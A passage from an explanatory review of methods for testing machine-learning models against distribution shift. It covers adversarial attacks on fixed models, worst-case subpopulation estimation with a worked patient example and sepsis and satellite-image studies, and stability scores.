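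In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that the benefits of training on altered images can be narrow. They fine-tuned three ResNet-50s on ImageNet with semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over half of the images. The networks were robust to new arrangements of the pattern but not to new colours. The patterns were fixed in advance, whereas PGD training computes its alterations to fool the network, so the result is only indirect evidence about PGD training.

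Developers can also replace the limit ε with something closer to the real shift. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models to learn how natural conditions change an image, then trains classifiers against the worst of those changes. It reports that the classifiers withstood stronger variation than they had seen in training. Evidence from images may not apply to other kinds of data, but *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit from adversarial training on audio.

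### Attacking a fixed model

A tester can search for a model's worst case without training it. The simplest way is to run the attack steps from adversarial training without the parameter update. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides a standard ranking of this kind using AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. A standard is useful because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

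Feng and colleagues report results for a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger. It correctly classifies 84.1 per cent of clean images, 54.6 per cent under a one-step attack, 45.9 per cent under a 20-step attack and 43.2 per cent under AutoAttack. The last figure is an upper limit on its accuracy under the strongest possible attack, since a better attack than AutoAttack might find more errors.

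Changing the attack affects the ranking of models less than it affects their measured accuracy. Feng and colleagues list one-step and AutoAttack results for nine adversarially trained networks, and the two attacks put 33 of the 36 pairs in the same order (τ = 0.83). Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for language models in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. Their fast tests gave nearly the same ranking as a full set of attacks (Spearman correlation 0.97) with about a thousandth of the computation.

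Testing models with attacks takes more computation than testing them with noise. Taori and colleagues used four attacks of 100 steps each. On all 50,000 validation images, these would take about 60 million forward-pass equivalents, 16 times as many as ImageNet-C. To save computation, they attacked most models on only a tenth of the images. The extra computation is worthwhile if someone may tamper with the inputs. It is harder to justify for predicting natural shift, because robustness to attacks, like robustness to corruptions, poorly predicts robustness on ImageNetV2.

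### Worst-case subpopulations

Another approach is to search the unaltered test data for the part where the model does worst. Suppose a diagnostic model has these error rates for four groups of patients.

| Group | Share of patients, per cent | Error rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 15 |
| D | 10 | 30 |

The average error is 9.4 per cent. The worst subpopulation that makes up a fifth of the patients, all of D and half of C, has an error of 22.5 per cent. If a hospital serves a different mix of the same patient types, and no type is more than five times as common as in the test data, the error there can't exceed 22.5 per cent.

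With many attributes, such as age, race and medical history together, there are too many groups to list. Li and colleagues define the worst-case loss for a subpopulation of share α as

W_α = min over η of { (1/α)·E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] + η },

where μ(Z) is the average loss for inputs with attributes Z, and (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. The best η is the cut-off that only a share α of the data exceeds. In the example, with α = 0.2 and η = 15, the formula gives 5 × 0.1 × 15 + 15 = 22.5. The estimation takes four steps:

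1. Choose the attributes and the smallest share α that matters.
2. Split the test data into parts and, using all parts but one, train an error predictor that estimates the tested model's loss from the attributes.
3. In the remaining part, select the share α with the highest predicted loss.
4. Average the predicted losses there and correct the result with the actual losses. Repeat for each part and average.

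The error predictor is necessary because selecting the inputs with the highest actual losses would just pick out the model's mistakes. Any model with a 10 per cent error rate would then be wrong on every input in its worst tenth. The tested model processes each test input only once, so this method can take less computation than a noise test, but the tester needs labelled data that record the relevant attributes.

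Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, describe a method that lets the tester hold some attributes fixed while others shift. They used it to estimate how well a model would diagnose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, if doctors ordered a laboratory test for different patients while demographics and the rate of sepsis stayed the same. In their data, 11 per cent of patients had the test. In the 39 per cent of the data estimated to be worst for the model, 23 per cent had it, which matched the rate at another hospital. The model's accuracy at that hospital was about the same as the estimate for that 39 per cent.

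This result is encouraging because the estimate used no data from the other hospital, but it covers only one model and one new hospital in the same health network. The measure was accuracy, which can hide missed cases. Because only 2.1 per cent of patients have sepsis, a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9 per cent accurate.

Li and colleagues argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues miscalculate the correction in step 4 by estimating the cut-off η separately instead of finding the minimum again. The objection seems weak, because the true η minimises the expression, so a small error in η has almost no effect on the result.

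Li and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the choice a buyer faces. They took four classifiers of land use in satellite images, which had nearly equal accuracy on images taken up to 2013, and compared them on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy, older images | Average loss, older images | Accuracy, newer images | Accuracy, newer images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned and blended | 61 | 2.78 | 56 | 38 |
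| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61 | 2.78 | 53 | 33 |
| DenseNet, trained for stability across domains | 59 | 2.44 | 51 | 31 |
| DPN-68 | 61 | 2.75 | 53 | 31 |

Selecting by average loss on the older images would have picked the DenseNet trained for stability, which was the least accurate overall on the newer ones. Selecting by worst-case loss, calculated from the older images alone, picked the CLIP model, which was the most accurate. Few noise tests have been checked this directly on models with nearly equal clean accuracy. But a random choice among the four models would have been right a quarter of the time, and the CLIP model also had far more pretraining data than the others.

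The search can only reweight cases that are already in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency-department records can't be used to assess how a model would perform in intensive care, where different events occur. A noise test can at least create inputs that aren't in the data. The two tests therefore cover different risks, so a hospital worried about both new patients and ageing equipment has reason to run both.

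### How much change a model can withstand

A worst-case test requires the tester to fix the size of the shift in advance. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes it as more intuitive to ask how much shift a model can take before its performance becomes unacceptable. In the patient example, if the hospital accepts an error rate of at most 15 per cent, the model is acceptable on every subpopulation that makes up at least 47 per cent of the data.

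Blanchet and colleagues extend this idea to altered inputs. Their stability score is the smallest total perturbation that raises a model's average loss to a chosen level. The perturbation can move an input, change its weight in the average, or do both, and the tester sets the price of each. For a neural network, the search repeats three steps:

1. Move each input by gradient steps that raise the loss, minus a charge for the distance moved.
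2. Give more weight to inputs whose loss after the move, minus that charge, is highest.
3. Adjust a single number that controls the overall pressure, until the weighted loss reaches the chosen level.

The first step is essentially the attack from adversarial training. In training, the outer loop updates all of the model's parameters, but here it updates only that one number, so the model stays fixed.

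Blanchet and colleagues tested small networks that predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 a year. The adversarially trained network was the most stable when the stability measure put a small penalty on moving inputs, and the network trained with extra weight on high losses was the most stable when the measure put a small penalty on reweighting. Both were more stable than the ordinary network. The same pattern appeared in predictions of health insurance and COVID-19 deaths, so a developer needs some idea of the likely shift before choosing a training method.

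They also used the score to improve a model. When they allowed only one feature to change at a time, the income model was unusually sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian. Its accuracy was 72 per cent for the worst-off racial group, compared with 82 per cent overall. Adversarial training on that feature alone raised the worst-off group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial features did.

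The comparison of training methods measures stability under the same kinds of perturbation that define the score, so it can't show that the most stable network would do best under a real shift in the data. The income data cover every American state, so researchers could check this by scoring the networks on Californians and then testing them on people from other states.
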